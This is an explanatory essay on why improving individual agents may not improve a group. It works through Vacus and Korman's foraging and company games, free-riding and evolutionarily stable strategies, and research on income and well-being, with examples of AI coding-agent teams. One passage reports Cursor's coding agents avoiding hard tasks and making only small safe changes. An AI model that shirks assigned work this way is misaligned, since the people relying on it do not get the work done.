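# Why better individual agents may not make a better group in bottom-up multi-agent systems, and what designers can do

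## What is the bottom-up assumption, and why do designers rely on it?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in shared surroundings. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions using what it knows about its situation, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. A company, a flock of birds looking for seeds and a set of AI programs writing software together are all multi-agent systems. People who build or manage such groups care mostly about what the group achieves, but they can most easily change its individual members, for example by training a worker or replacing an AI model with a better one. The bottom-up assumption is the belief that improving the members improves the group, provided that nobody disturbs the system while it runs.

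The belief can be false. In *Enhanced Food Availability can Deteriorate Fitness through Excessive Scrounging*, Vacus and Korman (2023) analysed two small mathematical games, one about animals gathering food and one about workers in a company, in which members can live off each other's effort. Under some conditions, raising everyone's ability leads members to make the full effort so much less often that they all end up worse off. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a peer-reviewed version as *Abundant resources can trigger reduced consumption* (2024).

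### Bottom-up and top-down design

Crespi, Galstyan and Lerman explain in *Top-down vs bottom-up methodologies in multi-agent system design* (2008) that in top-down design, the designer starts with a solution that relies on global knowledge, then decentralises it by replacing that knowledge with communication between the agents. In bottom-up design, the designer starts with what each component must do and can do, and the behaviour of the whole emerges as the components interact with each other and their environment.

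Outside engineering, "bottom-up" mostly means that a group's behaviour arises from its members' own choices, with no authority directing them. Few organisations are entirely bottom-up, but some have moved a long way in that direction. Bill Anderson, chief executive of the German drug and agriculture company Bayer, wrote in Fortune (2024) that Bayer was handing 95% of decisions to the people who do the work and replacing annual budgets with 90-day sprints by self-directed teams. According to a Fortune (2024) report a few weeks later, Bayer planned to have 5,000 to 6,000 teams, each choosing its own projects and regrouping after 90 days. Bayer has since cut its management layers by half and its management roles by two thirds. Anderson's argument for the change is close to the bottom-up assumption. He says the company already hires highly trained people, but eight layers of hierarchy stop them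 from doing good work.

Teams of AI agents can work in a similar way. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude model write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. No agent was in charge. Each one picked a task, usually the next most obvious one, and claimed it by writing a text file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the team wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

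Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, also began with a flat team of coding agents. At first the agents spent most of their time waiting for each other to release shared files, so twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor fixed the waiting, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The company replaced this design with one that divided the agents into planners and workers, a step towards top-down control. This is one firm's account of its own product, with no controlled comparison, but it shows that a team of capable agents with nobody in charge can leave the hard work undone.

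### Why designers trust the assumption

As Vacus and Korman describe it, the bottom-up assumption is that better individual performance should lead to better group performance, as long as the system progresses naturally and nothing outside disrupts it. They call this assumption fundamental to bottom-up approaches.

*Organizational Linkages* (1994), a report by a US National Research Council panel, found much the same belief behind industrial psychologists' efforts to select, train and motivate workers. The psychologists assumed that individual gains would ultimately make the whole enterprise more productive. Researchers rarely tested this assumption, because they almost always measured results at the level where they intervened, usually that of the individual. Yet American firms spent an estimated $154 billion on computers and related technology in 1990 with no apparent effect on measures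 of organisational productivity. The panel acknowledged that poor measurement could explain some of this.

Builders of AI teams have more recent grounds for confidence. Carlini used the compiler project to test the whole Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Better members seem to have made a better team. But Carlini also worked on the system around the agents, and most of the human effort went into its tests and feedback. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so having more agents did not help. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could work on different bugs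 in different files.

Designers also concentrate on the individual agent because some teams are very large. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 autonomous agents in solving a famous problem about fluid flow. People can set the goal for a group that large, but they can hardly check each agent's choices, and a better underlying model improves every agent at once.

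*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) says that much recent AI research implicitly makes a related assumption, that a larger team always does better. This assumption concerns the number of agents and can fail for reasons unrelated to their ability. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) disagrees with the bottom-up assumption itself and holds that more capable agents do not necessarily form a more capable collective.

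### The condition about the other agents

Jensen and Lesser (2002), in *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, gave an earlier and more careful version of the assumption, which they called the local improvement assumption. Under this assumption, if one or more agents perform better and all the others perform just as they did before, the system will perform better.

Under that condition, the assumption is hard to fault. In the simplest case Jensen and Lesser consider, the system's performance is the sum of what its agents achieve, so if one term rises and the others stay the same, the sum rises. But the others seldom stay the same. Jensen and Lesser define each agent's performance as a function of the state of every agent and of the environment, so a change in one agent can alter what the others achieve. It can also give them a reason to behave differently. Similarly, in Vacus and Korman's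 foraging game, a rise in ability always raises payoffs if nobody changes strategy, so any fall must come from the members' response.

Jensen and Lesser use "social pathology" for any case in which the way agents interact keeps local improvements from improving the system. They describe four such pathologies and expect there are more.

The best-known case is the tragedy of the commons, in which an agent benefits from using more of a shared resource but lowers the resource's value to everyone else. Suppose a computer processor has a capacity of 100 units, and each agent that uses it takes up 2 units because the processor has to switch between jobs. Ten agents use 20 units for switching and leave 80 for useful computation, which gives each agent the 8 units it needs. When an eleventh agent joins, switching takes 22 units and useful computation falls to 78.

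If the agents share the processor equally, the newcomer still gains, going from nothing to about 7.1 units, while the other ten lose about 9.1 units between them. By the same arithmetic, an agent that would otherwise get nothing gains by joining until 49 agents are on the processor, when their useful work totals 2 units. The newcomer gains because it has started to use the processor, not because it has become more able. Vacus and Korman's result is stranger, because in their games everyone can lose when everyone's ability rises.

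Lock-in arises when agents gain by conforming to one another. Each agent that adopts the prevailing standard may be better off, but the group becomes less diverse and so less able to withstand a sudden change or an attack, such as a computer virus. The local improvement assumption can fail here even when its condition holds, because diversity is a property of the group and may not affect any one agent's performance. Cycling occurs when one agent's change prompts another to change, in a repeating loop. In an arms race, for instance, two countries can spend heavily for decades without either becoming safer. Blocking occurs when an agent occupies a role and keeps others from filling it, even though a different arrangement would serve the system better.

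A designer could rule all this out by making the agents independent, so that no agent's actions affected another's performance. But Jensen and Lesser point out that this would also stop the agents from helping one another, and that help is the reason for having a multi-agent system.

### Free-riding and equilibrium

In Vacus and Korman's games the damaging response is free-riding, which means putting in less effort while sharing in what others produce. The classic setting is a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, members of a group may have an incentive not to contribute when each member's benefit depends mainly on what others put in, a member who contributes is likely to lose more than they gain by it, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. In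 David Hume's eighteenth-century example, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand neighbours can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The entry also counts the tragedy of the commons as a form of this problem, in which people fail to contribute restraint in using a shared resource.

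Free-riding is not always the best choice. Someone who would let millions of other taxpayers fund the police might join a local patrol if there were no police. In Vacus and Korman's games, members face a similar choice between being a producer, who makes the full effort, and a scrounger, who makes little and relies on what others produce. Scrounging can work well in a group full of producers and badly in a group with hardly any. When both are true, the group may settle at a mixture of producers and scroungers.

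Such a resting point is an equilibrium, a state in which no member gains by changing only its own behaviour. An equilibrium may be bad for everybody, since the definition doesn't rule out gains that members could make by changing together.

Vacus and Korman use a stricter notion from evolutionary biology, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is an equilibrium strategy that a few members behaving differently cannot displace. A strategy in their games is a probability of acting as a producer. Write π(q, p) for the payoff that a member can expect if it produces with probability q while all the others produce with probability p. Then p\* is an ESS if, for every other probability q, one of these holds:

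- π(p\*, p\*) > π(q, p\*), so that a lone member who switches to q does worse than before; or
- π(p\*, p\*) = π(q, p\*) and π(p\*, q) > π(q, q), so that switching costs nothing at first, but among members who play q the original strategy does better.

Suppose that producing and scrounging have equal payoffs when the others produce with probability p\*, that producing has the higher payoff when they produce less often, and that scrounging has the higher payoff when they produce more often. Then p\* is the only ESS, because any drift away from it favors a move back. With a single ESS, Vacus and Korman can compare a group before and after a rise in ability without guessing which of several ESSs it would reach. They still have to assume that members have time to adjust and reach it.

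### Less than expected, nothing, or a loss

The National Research Council's panel asked whether a work group's productivity rises by 10 percent, more, or less when new computers raise its members' productivity by 10 percent on average. Suppose ten workers each make 10 items a day, 100 in all, and training raises what each can make to 11. A manager who assumes everyone will carry on as before expects 110. If one worker responds by halving their effort, the total is only 104.5. If that worker drops to a single item a day, the total stays at 100, and if they stop altogether, the other nine make 99, which is less than the group made before the training.

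Free-riding is only one possible cause of these results. *Individual and Organizational Productivity* (Goodman, Lerch and Mukhopadhyay, 1994) gives the example of a car plant that speeds up its body shop but may produce no more cars unless the later stages speed up too. The panel also described how a group's output might fall while each person's productivity rose, if computers led people to work separately on a job that requires close collaboration.

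A reversal occurs when ability rises and the members' payoff at equilibrium falls. Vacus and Korman call this the Reverse-Correlation phenomenon. A fall in group output is a different kind of loss. In the foraging game, payoff and output fall together because the animals eat everything they find. In the company game, they need not fall together, because effort lowers a worker's well-being and each further rise in pay adds less to it.

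## How can better foragers end up with less food?

Vacus and Korman illustrate their foraging game with animals picking fruit from trees. Every animal can reach the low-hanging fruit, but only those that make the full effort can get the fruit higher up. Some of what each animal picks falls to the ground, where others can eat it.

### The rules of the game

Each of n animals chooses to be a producer or a scrounger. A producer finds 1 + γ calories, 1 from high-hanging fruit and γ from low-hanging fruit. A scrounger spends its time scanning the ground for fallen fruit and picks only low-hanging fruit, so it finds γ calories by itself. A higher ability parameter γ can represent more skilful animals or a richer forest, because either would let every animal find more low-hanging fruit.

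Whoever finds food eats a fraction s of it, the finder's share. The finder and all the scroungers then split the rest equally, and the other producers get none of it. If k of the n animals are producers, there are n − k scroungers, so each producer's fallen fruit goes 1 + n − k ways. Vacus and Korman therefore give these payoffs, in calories eaten:

- for a producer, s(1 + γ) + (1 − s)(1 + γ)/(1 + n − k)
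- for a scrounger, γ + k(1 − s)(1 + γ)/(1 + n − k)

Each producer eats its finder's share plus one portion of its own fallen fruit. Each scrounger eats γ plus one portion from each of the k producers. Scroungers also take fruit from one another, but they all find the same amount, so these exchanges cancel out.

Every animal finds γ, and each of the k producers finds 1 more. Since the animals eat everything they find, each of the n animals eats γ + k/n on average. If every animal produces with probability p, each can expect to eat γ + p. More ability raises γ but can lower p by making scrounging more attractive. The animals eat less overall when p falls by more than γ rises.

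In the same expression, p lies between 0 and 1, so the payoff lies between γ and 1 + γ. Raising γ can therefore leave the animals with less food only if the rise is smaller than 1. Vacus and Korman illustrate this by comparing γ = 0 with γ = 1. Even if every animal scrounges at γ = 1, each eats 1 calorie, the most they can average at γ = 0.

### What the classical game left out

Biologists had studied producer–scrounger games for decades before this. Setting γ = 0 gives the classical version, which has one type of food and in which scroungers find nothing by themselves. Uribe, Ávila-Chauvet and Mejía (2026), in *Personality Traits and Producer Behavior*, trace its main prediction to a 1991 model by Vickery and colleagues:

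P = a/F + 1/G

Here P is the proportion of producers, F is the amount of food in a patch, a is the amount the finder eats before any scrounger arrives, and G is the group size. The ratio a/F is the finder's share. Setting Vacus and Korman's two payoffs equal at γ = 0 gives the same formula.

Richer patches encourage scrounging in the classical game too. If F rises while a stays the same, a/F falls, and so does the proportion of producers. But the group still eats more, because if each producer finds one patch, the average animal eats P × F = a + F/G, which rises with F. So more scrounging is not enough to cause a reversal. Vacus and Korman added food that an animal can find without making the full effort.

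Their definition of equilibrium also differs slightly from the formula's. The formula gives the mixture at which producers and scroungers in the same group eat equally well. An ESS depends on what one animal would eat in each role if the others didn't change their behaviour, and in a small group one animal's switch noticeably changes the number of scroungers. With three animals, a finder's share of 1/4 and γ = 0, the formula gives 58% producers, but all three animals produce at the ESS.

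### An example with three animals

Suppose there are three animals and s = 1/4, so three quarters of what each producer finds falls to the ground. The table gives one animal's payoff at three levels of ability, depending on what the other two do. The first number in each cell is for producing and the second is for scrounging. The paper does not work through this case, but the numbers follow from its formulas.

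| The other two animals | γ = 1/3 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both produce | 1.33 / 1.33 | 1.60 / 1.80 | 2.00 / 2.50 |
| One produces | 0.83 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.25 / 1.50 |
| Neither produces | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

At γ = 1/3, producing is never worse than scrounging, and it is better if either of the others scrounges. All three animals produce, and each eats 1.33 calories.

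At γ = 1, scrounging is never worse than producing, and it is better if either of the other animals produces. All three therefore scrounge, and each eats 1 calorie. If all three produced, each would eat 2 calories, but one could then get 2.5 by switching to scrounging, which would leave the other two with 1.25 each. A second animal would then switch and go from 1.25 to 1.5, leaving the last producer with the same 1 calorie it would get by scrounging. The group finds 1 calorie less each time an animal stops producing.

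At γ = 0.6, an animal does better by scrounging if the other two both produce, and by producing if neither does. At equilibrium, each animal produces half the time, and both strategies have an expected payoff of 1.10.

To find the equilibrium at any level of ability, suppose that each of the other two animals produces with probability p. Averaging over what they might do gives an expected payoff of

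- s(1 + γ) + (1 − s)(1 + γ)(1 + p + p²)/3 for producing
- γ + (1 − s)(1 + γ)(2p + p²)/3 for scrounging

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of producing:

1 − (1 − s)(1 + γ)(2 + p)/3

The 1 is the calorie of high-hanging fruit an animal gains by producing. The rest is what it loses through the sharing rule, because it must share its own fallen fruit and can no longer eat anyone else's. This loss is proportional to (1 − s)(1 + γ), the amount of fruit each producer drops. When γ rises, producers drop more fruit, so the loss grows, but the gain from producing stays at 1 calorie.

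The loss also grows with p, because there is more fallen fruit to miss out on when the others produce more often. If γ rises, p therefore has to fall to bring the two strategies back into balance. Setting the advantage to zero gives

p = 3/((1 − s)(1 + γ)) − 2

whenever this lies between 0 and 1. For s = 1/4 it simplifies to 4/(1 + γ) − 2, which falls from 1 at γ = 1/3 to 0 at γ = 1. Every animal produces below that range, and none does above it.

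| Ability (γ) | Probability of producing (p) | Payoff at equilibrium | Payoff if all produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4/3 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The payoff falls from γ = 1/3 to γ = 1, fastest at the start. At γ = 1 the animals eat no more than they did at γ = 0, when there was no low-hanging fruit. Beyond that point all the animals have stopped producing, so the payoff rises again in step with γ. It returns to 1.33 only at γ = 4/3, when there is four times as much low-hanging fruit as at γ = 1/3.

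Vacus and Korman suggest that an effect like this could even shrink an animal population. If the animals settle into their new strategies before they reproduce, more available food could lead them to eat less and so have fewer young, and less food could have the opposite effect. This is a conjecture, since the model doesn't include births or deaths.

### Which groups the result covers

*Abundant resources can trigger reduced consumption*, the journal version of the paper, limits the claim to "certain circumstances". In the foraging game, the most important circumstances are group size and the finder's share.

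For three animals, Vacus and Korman prove in their Theorem 2 that whenever s is below 1/2, the equilibrium payoff falls over some range of γ as γ rises. They compare the payoffs at the two ends of the interval of γ in which animals mix their strategies. Everyone still produces at the lower end, and nobody does at the upper end. If s is below 1/2, the payoff is smaller at the upper end. Because the payoff changes smoothly across the interval, it must fall somewhere within it.

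A reversal happens whenever the finder's share s is below 1/2, but it can also happen at higher shares. The formula for p shows that with three animals, the payoff starts to fall as soon as scrounging appears if s is below 2/3. The loss shrinks as finders keep more. At s = 0, where a finder eats nothing before sharing, the animals can lose half their food. At s = 1/4 they can lose a quarter, and at s = 0.6 less than 1%.

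With two animals, the payoff drops abruptly at a single critical level of ability, γ = (1 + s)/(1 − s) (Theorem 2). Both animals produce below this level and both scrounge above it, so the payoff falls from 1 + γ to γ. On either side of the drop, the payoff rises with γ. Both animals switch at the same level because the advantage of producing is the same whatever the other animal does. For s = 1/4, the critical level is 5/3, and the payoff drops from 2.67 to 1.67. The drop occurs for any finder's share s below 1, but it matters less when s is high. At s = 0.9, it occurs at γ = 19 and takes the payoff from 20 to 19.

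For four animals, Vacus and Korman rely on simulations. A program calculates the payoffs and searches for the value of p at which producing and scrounging do equally well. At all three values of s that they plotted, the payoff fell over a large part of the range between γ = 0 and γ = 1. Because the simulations do not follow a group of animals over time, they show where the equilibrium is but not whether real animals would reach it.

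The proof for three animals can't be extended to four. It uses a condition that guarantees a reversal in a group of three or more, which is that n is smaller than both 1 + 1/s and 1 + 2/(1 − s). For n = 4, the first part requires s to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3, so no value of s meets both. Larger groups can't meet the condition either.

This is a limit of the proof, and reversals can still occur in groups that fail the condition. With four animals and s = 0.4, for example, the payoff falls from 1.11 to about 1.06, then rises to 1.22 when nobody produces. The proof would not detect this dip because it compares only the payoffs at the two ends.

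Even so, the effect fades quickly as groups grow. Calculating the equilibrium from Vacus and Korman's formulas with s = 1/4 shows that the payoff falls by at most 25% for three animals, about 10% for four and 0.2% for five. With six animals, it never falls.

A producer surrounded by many scroungers gets back almost none of its fallen fruit, so its payoff is little more than its finder's share, s(1 + γ), which rises with ability. As long as producers and scroungers coexist at equilibrium, they have the same expected payoff, so the scroungers' payoff rises too. The foraging game is therefore weak evidence that better members would harm a large group, at least when finders keep a reasonable part of what they find.

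### Producers must have something to lose

Vacus and Korman also prove that, in producer–scrounger games more generally, a reversal can occur only if a producer's payoff depends on how many of the others scrounge. They assume that a member's payoff never falls when the others produce more often, or when ability rises and everyone's strategy stays the same.

Suppose that producing guarantees every member a payoff that doesn't depend on what the others do. A rise in ability never reduces this guarantee. If anyone produces at equilibrium, the members' expected payoff equals the guarantee. If nobody does, scrounging must yield at least as much as the guarantee, or someone would start producing. So if some members produced before the rise in ability, the group can't end up with less than it had.

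The remaining case is a group in which nobody produced before the rise in ability. Each member was getting what a scrounger gets when everyone else scrounges too, which is the least a scrounger can get at that level of ability. After the rise, a scrounger gets at least that much whatever the others do. At equilibrium no member gets less than it could by scrounging, so none ends up with less food than before.

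In the foraging game, scroungers reduce a producer's payoff. In the example with three animals, a producer at γ = 1 eats 2 calories if the others also produce but only 1 if they both scrounge. A reversal requires this dependence on what the others do, but the dependence does not guarantee one. For example, with six animals and s = 1/4, scroungers still reduce a producer's payoff, yet there is no reversal.

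Suppose the rules change slightly so that a producer eats only its finder's share and leaves all its fallen fruit to the scroungers. Vacus and Korman give the producer's payoff in this version as 1 + γ, although by their own definition of the finder's share it should be s(1 + γ). Neither amount depends on the number of scroungers, so there can be no reversal.

But the animals eat less under the new rule when their ability is below 1, and the same amount when it is 1 or higher. With three animals and s = 1/4, each gets 0.25 calories at γ = 0, 0.33 at γ = 1/3 and 1 at γ = 1, compared with 1, 1.33 and 1 under the original rule. The payoff now rises steadily with ability only because producing brings in so little that the animals do badly even when ability is low. A designer who cared only about avoiding reversals would therefore choose the worse rule.

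### What kind of ability improves

Vacus and Korman compare their result to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer once drivers adjust their routes. *Braess's Paradox in Epidemic Game* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar effect in a model where people choose between vaccination, self-protection and doing nothing. Making self-protection more likely to succeed did not necessarily reduce the size of the epidemic or raise the average payoff. In both cases, the improvement makes one option more attractive, and people change their choices in response.

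The foraging game works in much the same way. A rise in γ lets every animal pick more low-hanging fruit without making the full effort. Full effort always adds 1 calorie of high-hanging fruit, so that calorie becomes a smaller share of what a producer finds.

The same formulas imply that finding more high-hanging fruit can't lower the average payoff, whatever the size of the group. Let h be the amount of high-hanging fruit that a producer finds, so that it finds h + γ in total and the average payoff is γ + hp. In Vacus and Korman's version, h is always 1. Multiplying both h and γ by the same number multiplies every payoff by that number and leaves the choice between producing and scrounging unchanged. The probability of producing, p, therefore depends only on the ratio of γ to h. Raising h lowers this ratio, so the animals produce at least as often as before, and γ + hp can't fall.

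When γ = 0.6 and h = 1, the three animals with s = 1/4 each produce half the time and eat 1.10 calories. Adding 0.4 to the low-hanging fruit raises what a producer finds from 1.6 to 2, but all three animals stop producing and each eats 1.00. Adding 0.4 to the high-hanging fruit instead also raises what a producer finds to 2, but each animal then produces 80% of the time and eats 1.72.

Adding high-hanging fruit can make no difference if there is too little of it to begin with. At γ = 1, nobody produces until h exceeds 1, so raising h from 0.5 to 1 leaves every animal with the same 1 calorie.

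Improving both skills by the same proportion is also safe. If the animals could find 10% more of each kind of fruit, they would produce exactly as often as before and eat 10% more.

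## Can more able workers produce less for their company?

Vacus and Korman's second game is set in a company. Workers care about their pay and how hard they must work for it, while the company's interest is in what they produce, so the workers' payoff and the group's output need not rise or fall together.

### The rules of the company game

Each of n equally able workers makes one part of a joint product. A producer spends effort c and makes a part of quality γ. A scrounger spends none and makes a part of quality aγ, where a is a fixed fraction below 1. Both succeed with the same probability, and a worker who fails adds nothing. Total output is the sum of the parts' qualities.

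Effort adds (1 − a)γ to the quality of a part, an amount proportional to ability. A proportional improvement did no harm in the foraging game, so if more able workers produce less for their company, the cause must be different.

The company pays each worker s times the worker's own output plus (1 − s) times the average output of the others. At s = 1, workers are paid only for their own output, and at s = 1/n, everyone gets an equal share of the total. A utility function φ converts pay into satisfaction. A scrounger's payoff is φ(pay), and a producer's is φ(pay) − c. Vacus and Korman assume that φ never falls as pay rises, flattens as pay grows, and has an upper limit. They note that the same game could describe a team of researchers who share prestige instead of pay.

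### If every rise in pay counts the same

Suppose first that satisfaction equals pay, so φ(x) = x, with no upper limit. A successful worker who makes the effort earns s(1 − a)γ more than one who doesn't, whatever the others do. Everyone scrounges until ability reaches the critical level at which the extra pay is worth the effort, and above that level everyone produces. Vacus and Korman prove for two workers that payoff and output always rise with ability. The same reasoning covers larger groups, because the gain from effort still doesn't depend on what colleagues do.

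Free-riding can occur in this version too. For example, if two workers always succeed, with a = 1/2, s = 1/2 and c = 0.2, one worker's effort adds γ/2 to output but only γ/4 to that worker's pay. When γ is between 0.4 and 0.8, both workers would be better off if both made the effort, but neither does. Training that raises γ above 0.8 ends the free-riding.

### An example with two workers

The two-worker example below keeps the same numbers, but satisfaction stops rising when pay reaches 1, so φ(x) = min(1, x). Vacus and Korman use this function in some of their simulations. They do not work through this example, but its figures follow from their rules.

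| Who makes the effort | Pay at γ = 1 | Payoff at γ = 1 | Pay at γ = 1.2 | Payoff at γ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 0.80 each | 1.20 | 0.80 each |
| One | 0.75 | 0.55 for the producer, 0.75 for the scrounger | 0.90 | 0.70 for the producer, 0.90 for the scrounger |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 each | 0.60 | 0.60 each |

At γ = 1, a worker does better by producing, whatever the colleague does. Producing yields a payoff of 0.80 instead of 0.75 if the colleague produces, and 0.55 instead of 0.50 if the colleague scrounges. Both therefore produce, so total output is 2 and each gets 0.80.

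At γ = 1.2, a worker whose colleague produces earns 0.90 by scrounging. Effort would raise that pay to 1.20 but satisfaction only from 0.90 to 1, a gain of 0.10, which is less than the effort cost of 0.2. If the colleague scrounges, effort raises both pay and satisfaction from 0.60 to 0.90, a gain of 0.30, which exceeds the cost. So each worker wants to produce only if the other doesn't.

Let p be the probability that the colleague produces. The advantage of producing is then

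p(0.80 − 0.90) + (1 − p)(0.70 − 0.60) = 0.1 − 0.2p

This falls as p rises and is zero at p = 1/2, which is therefore the only ESS. Each worker makes 1.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half, or 0.9 on average, so total output is 1.8. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.75. Ability has risen by 20%, but output has fallen by 10% and the workers are worse off.

Some of the workers' loss comes from failing to coordinate. At γ = 1.2, their average payoff is 0.80 if at least one of them produces and 0.60 if neither does, which happens a quarter of the time. By taking turns they could get back to 0.80, although the company would still get only 1.8. But taking turns wouldn't help at γ = 1.1, where it would give them 0.725 on average, less than the 0.756 they get at the ESS.

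The next table follows the same pair over a wider range of ability.

| Ability (γ) | Probability of producing (p) | Total output | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.75 |
| 4/3 | 0.4 | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Scrounging starts when γ passes about 1.07, where output is 2.13. The payoff dips to about 0.74 and is back at 0.80 by γ = 4/3, but output doesn't return to 2.13 until γ reaches 2.13. At γ = 2 the company gets exactly what it got at γ = 1, because the workers have used all of their doubled ability to work less.

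### Satisfied workers can look like free-riders

In this example, workers share in each other's output and stop caring about pay above 1. Setting s = 1 removes the sharing and changes nothing else.

Each worker now compares min(1, γ) − 0.2 from producing with min(1, γ/2) from scrounging. Between γ = 1 and γ = 1.6, producing yields 0.80 and scrounging yields less. At γ = 1.6 a scrounger's output is 0.8, so scrounging also yields 0.80, and above that it yields more. As γ passes 1.6, both workers stop making the effort and total output drops from 3.2 to 1.6. They stop because each can earn enough without the effort, not because either is living off the other. Their payoff never falls, because a reversal requires a producer's payoff to depend on what the others do, and it no longer does.

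A fall in output after training therefore does not prove free-riding. To tell the two causes apart, a manager would have to find out whether workers ease off because of what their colleagues produce or because of what they earn by themselves. Both causes matter in the example. At γ = 1.2, the pair who do not share produce 2.4 and get 0.80 each, while the pair who share produce 1.8 and get 0.75 each.

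### The theorem and the simulations

Vacus and Korman's main results use a smoother function, φ(x) = 1 − exp(−2x). Satisfaction rises with pay and approaches 1 without reaching it. Pay of 0.5 gives a satisfaction of 0.63, pay of 1 gives 0.86 and pay of 2 gives 0.98.

Their Theorem 15 covers two workers who each succeed half the time, with a = 1/2. For every s below 1, there is an effort cost c and a range of ability over which the payoff at the ESS falls as ability rises. This holds even if a worker's pay depends almost entirely on their own output.

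The proof chooses the cost to suit s. It starts from a level of ability and picks a cost that is more than effort gains a worker whose colleague produces, but less than it gains one whose colleague scrounges. As in the example, each then wants to produce only if the other doesn't, and they mix. Writing E for exp(sγ), the payoff at the ESS is

1 − cE(E + 1)/(E − 1)

This falls as γ rises once E is above 1 + √2, which means once sγ is above about 0.88.

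A reversal is possible for every s below 1, but the range of effort costs that produce one becomes very narrow as s approaches 1. At γ = 2, the effort cost must lie between 0.066 and 0.080 if s = 0.5, between 0.058 and 0.063 if s = 0.9, and between 0.0583 and 0.0589 if s = 0.99. A company that pays people mostly for their own work would therefore see a reversal only if its effort cost happened to fall within a narrow range.

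The theorem covers only payoffs, but under the same formulas output can fall much further. With s = 0.5 and c = 0.07, raising γ from 1.81 to 2.34 lowers the payoff by under 4%, from 0.59 to 0.57, while total output falls from 1.81 to 1.17.

Vacus and Korman simulated four workers with the same function, the same success probability, a = 1/2 and s = 0.6. Payoff and total production both fell as ability rose over a range that depended on the effort cost. At an effort cost of 0.07, their rules imply that payoff falls from 0.59 to 0.56 and total production from 3.0 to 2.1 as γ rises from 1.51 to 2.07. They also found declines in both with φ(x) = min(1, x) and s = 0.7.

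Unlike in the foraging game, the effect can persist in large groups. With φ(x) = 1 − exp(−2x), the satisfaction a worker still lacks is exp(−2 × pay). Pay is a sum of contributions from all the workers, so this shortfall is a product with one factor for each of them. When a colleague produces more, the shortfall shrinks, and so does the amount a worker can gain through their own effort. For n workers, this gives exactly the payoff formula above, and only the range of suitable costs changes. With s = 0.6 and c = 0.07, the payoff still falls by about 4% in a very large group.

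### Does satisfaction really level off?

All of this depends on the shape of φ, and Vacus and Korman acknowledge that some functions that flatten towards a limit produce no reversal. They defend their choice by citing *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), in which Kahneman and Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of US residents. Emotional well-being, measured by questions about the previous day's feelings, rose with household income only up to about $75,000 a year.

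But Kahneman and Deaton also asked people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. Those ratings kept rising steadily with the logarithm of income, well past $120,000. A worker deciding whether a bigger bonus is worth the effort may think more about how good their life is overall than about yesterday's mood.

Later work weakened the finding about mood too. Matthew Killingsworth had used smartphone prompts to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at that moment, and found no plateau. He and Kahneman then reanalysed those data, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, at an income of about $100,000. For people in the middle, happiness kept rising in step with the logarithm of income, and for the happiest 30% it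 rose faster than that. The researchers concluded that the original survey's yes-or-no questions could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish happy people from even happier ones.

Suppose that in the company game φ(x) = log x and every worker always makes something. A 10% rise in ability then raises everyone's pay by 10%, no matter who produces and who scrounges, so it adds log 1.1 to every possible payoff. The choice between producing and scrounging doesn't change, and payoff and output both rise. If workers also receive a fixed basic salary, a rise in ability makes effort more attractive.

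So greater ability reduces effort only if satisfaction from income flattens faster than a logarithm does. It isn't enough for each extra dollar to add less satisfaction than the one before, because that is true of a logarithm too. If the 2023 analysis is right, satisfaction flattens this fast for a minority of people.

The question is still open. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Bennedsen (2024) reanalysed the same smartphone data, using a statistical procedure to locate the bend in the line instead of fixing it at $100,000. Bennedsen found the bend between $175,000 and $250,000, and above about $200,000 well-being was flat for happy and unhappy people alike. Bennedsen calls this only some evidence and asks for more research. Even if the finding holds, it applies to few workers, since just over 9% of the sample had household incomes of $250,000 or more. In Europe the plateau may come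 sooner. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, using five surveys, puts the plateau for life satisfaction at €30,000 in France and €40,000 in Germany, but finds only a partial one in the United States.

The answer also depends on which feelings count. In *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress*, Akkiraju and Rao (2025) found that among 2.05 million American adults, stress became more common as household income rose above about $63,000, while life satisfaction kept rising.

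None of this is good evidence about effort. The smartphone data and the American surveys compare people with different household incomes, rather than following one worker before and after a raise. The differences in happiness are also small. Killingsworth and colleagues found that median happiness was only about five points out of 100 higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. People are unlikely to decide how hard to work based on such a slight difference in mood.

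### When the pay itself levels off

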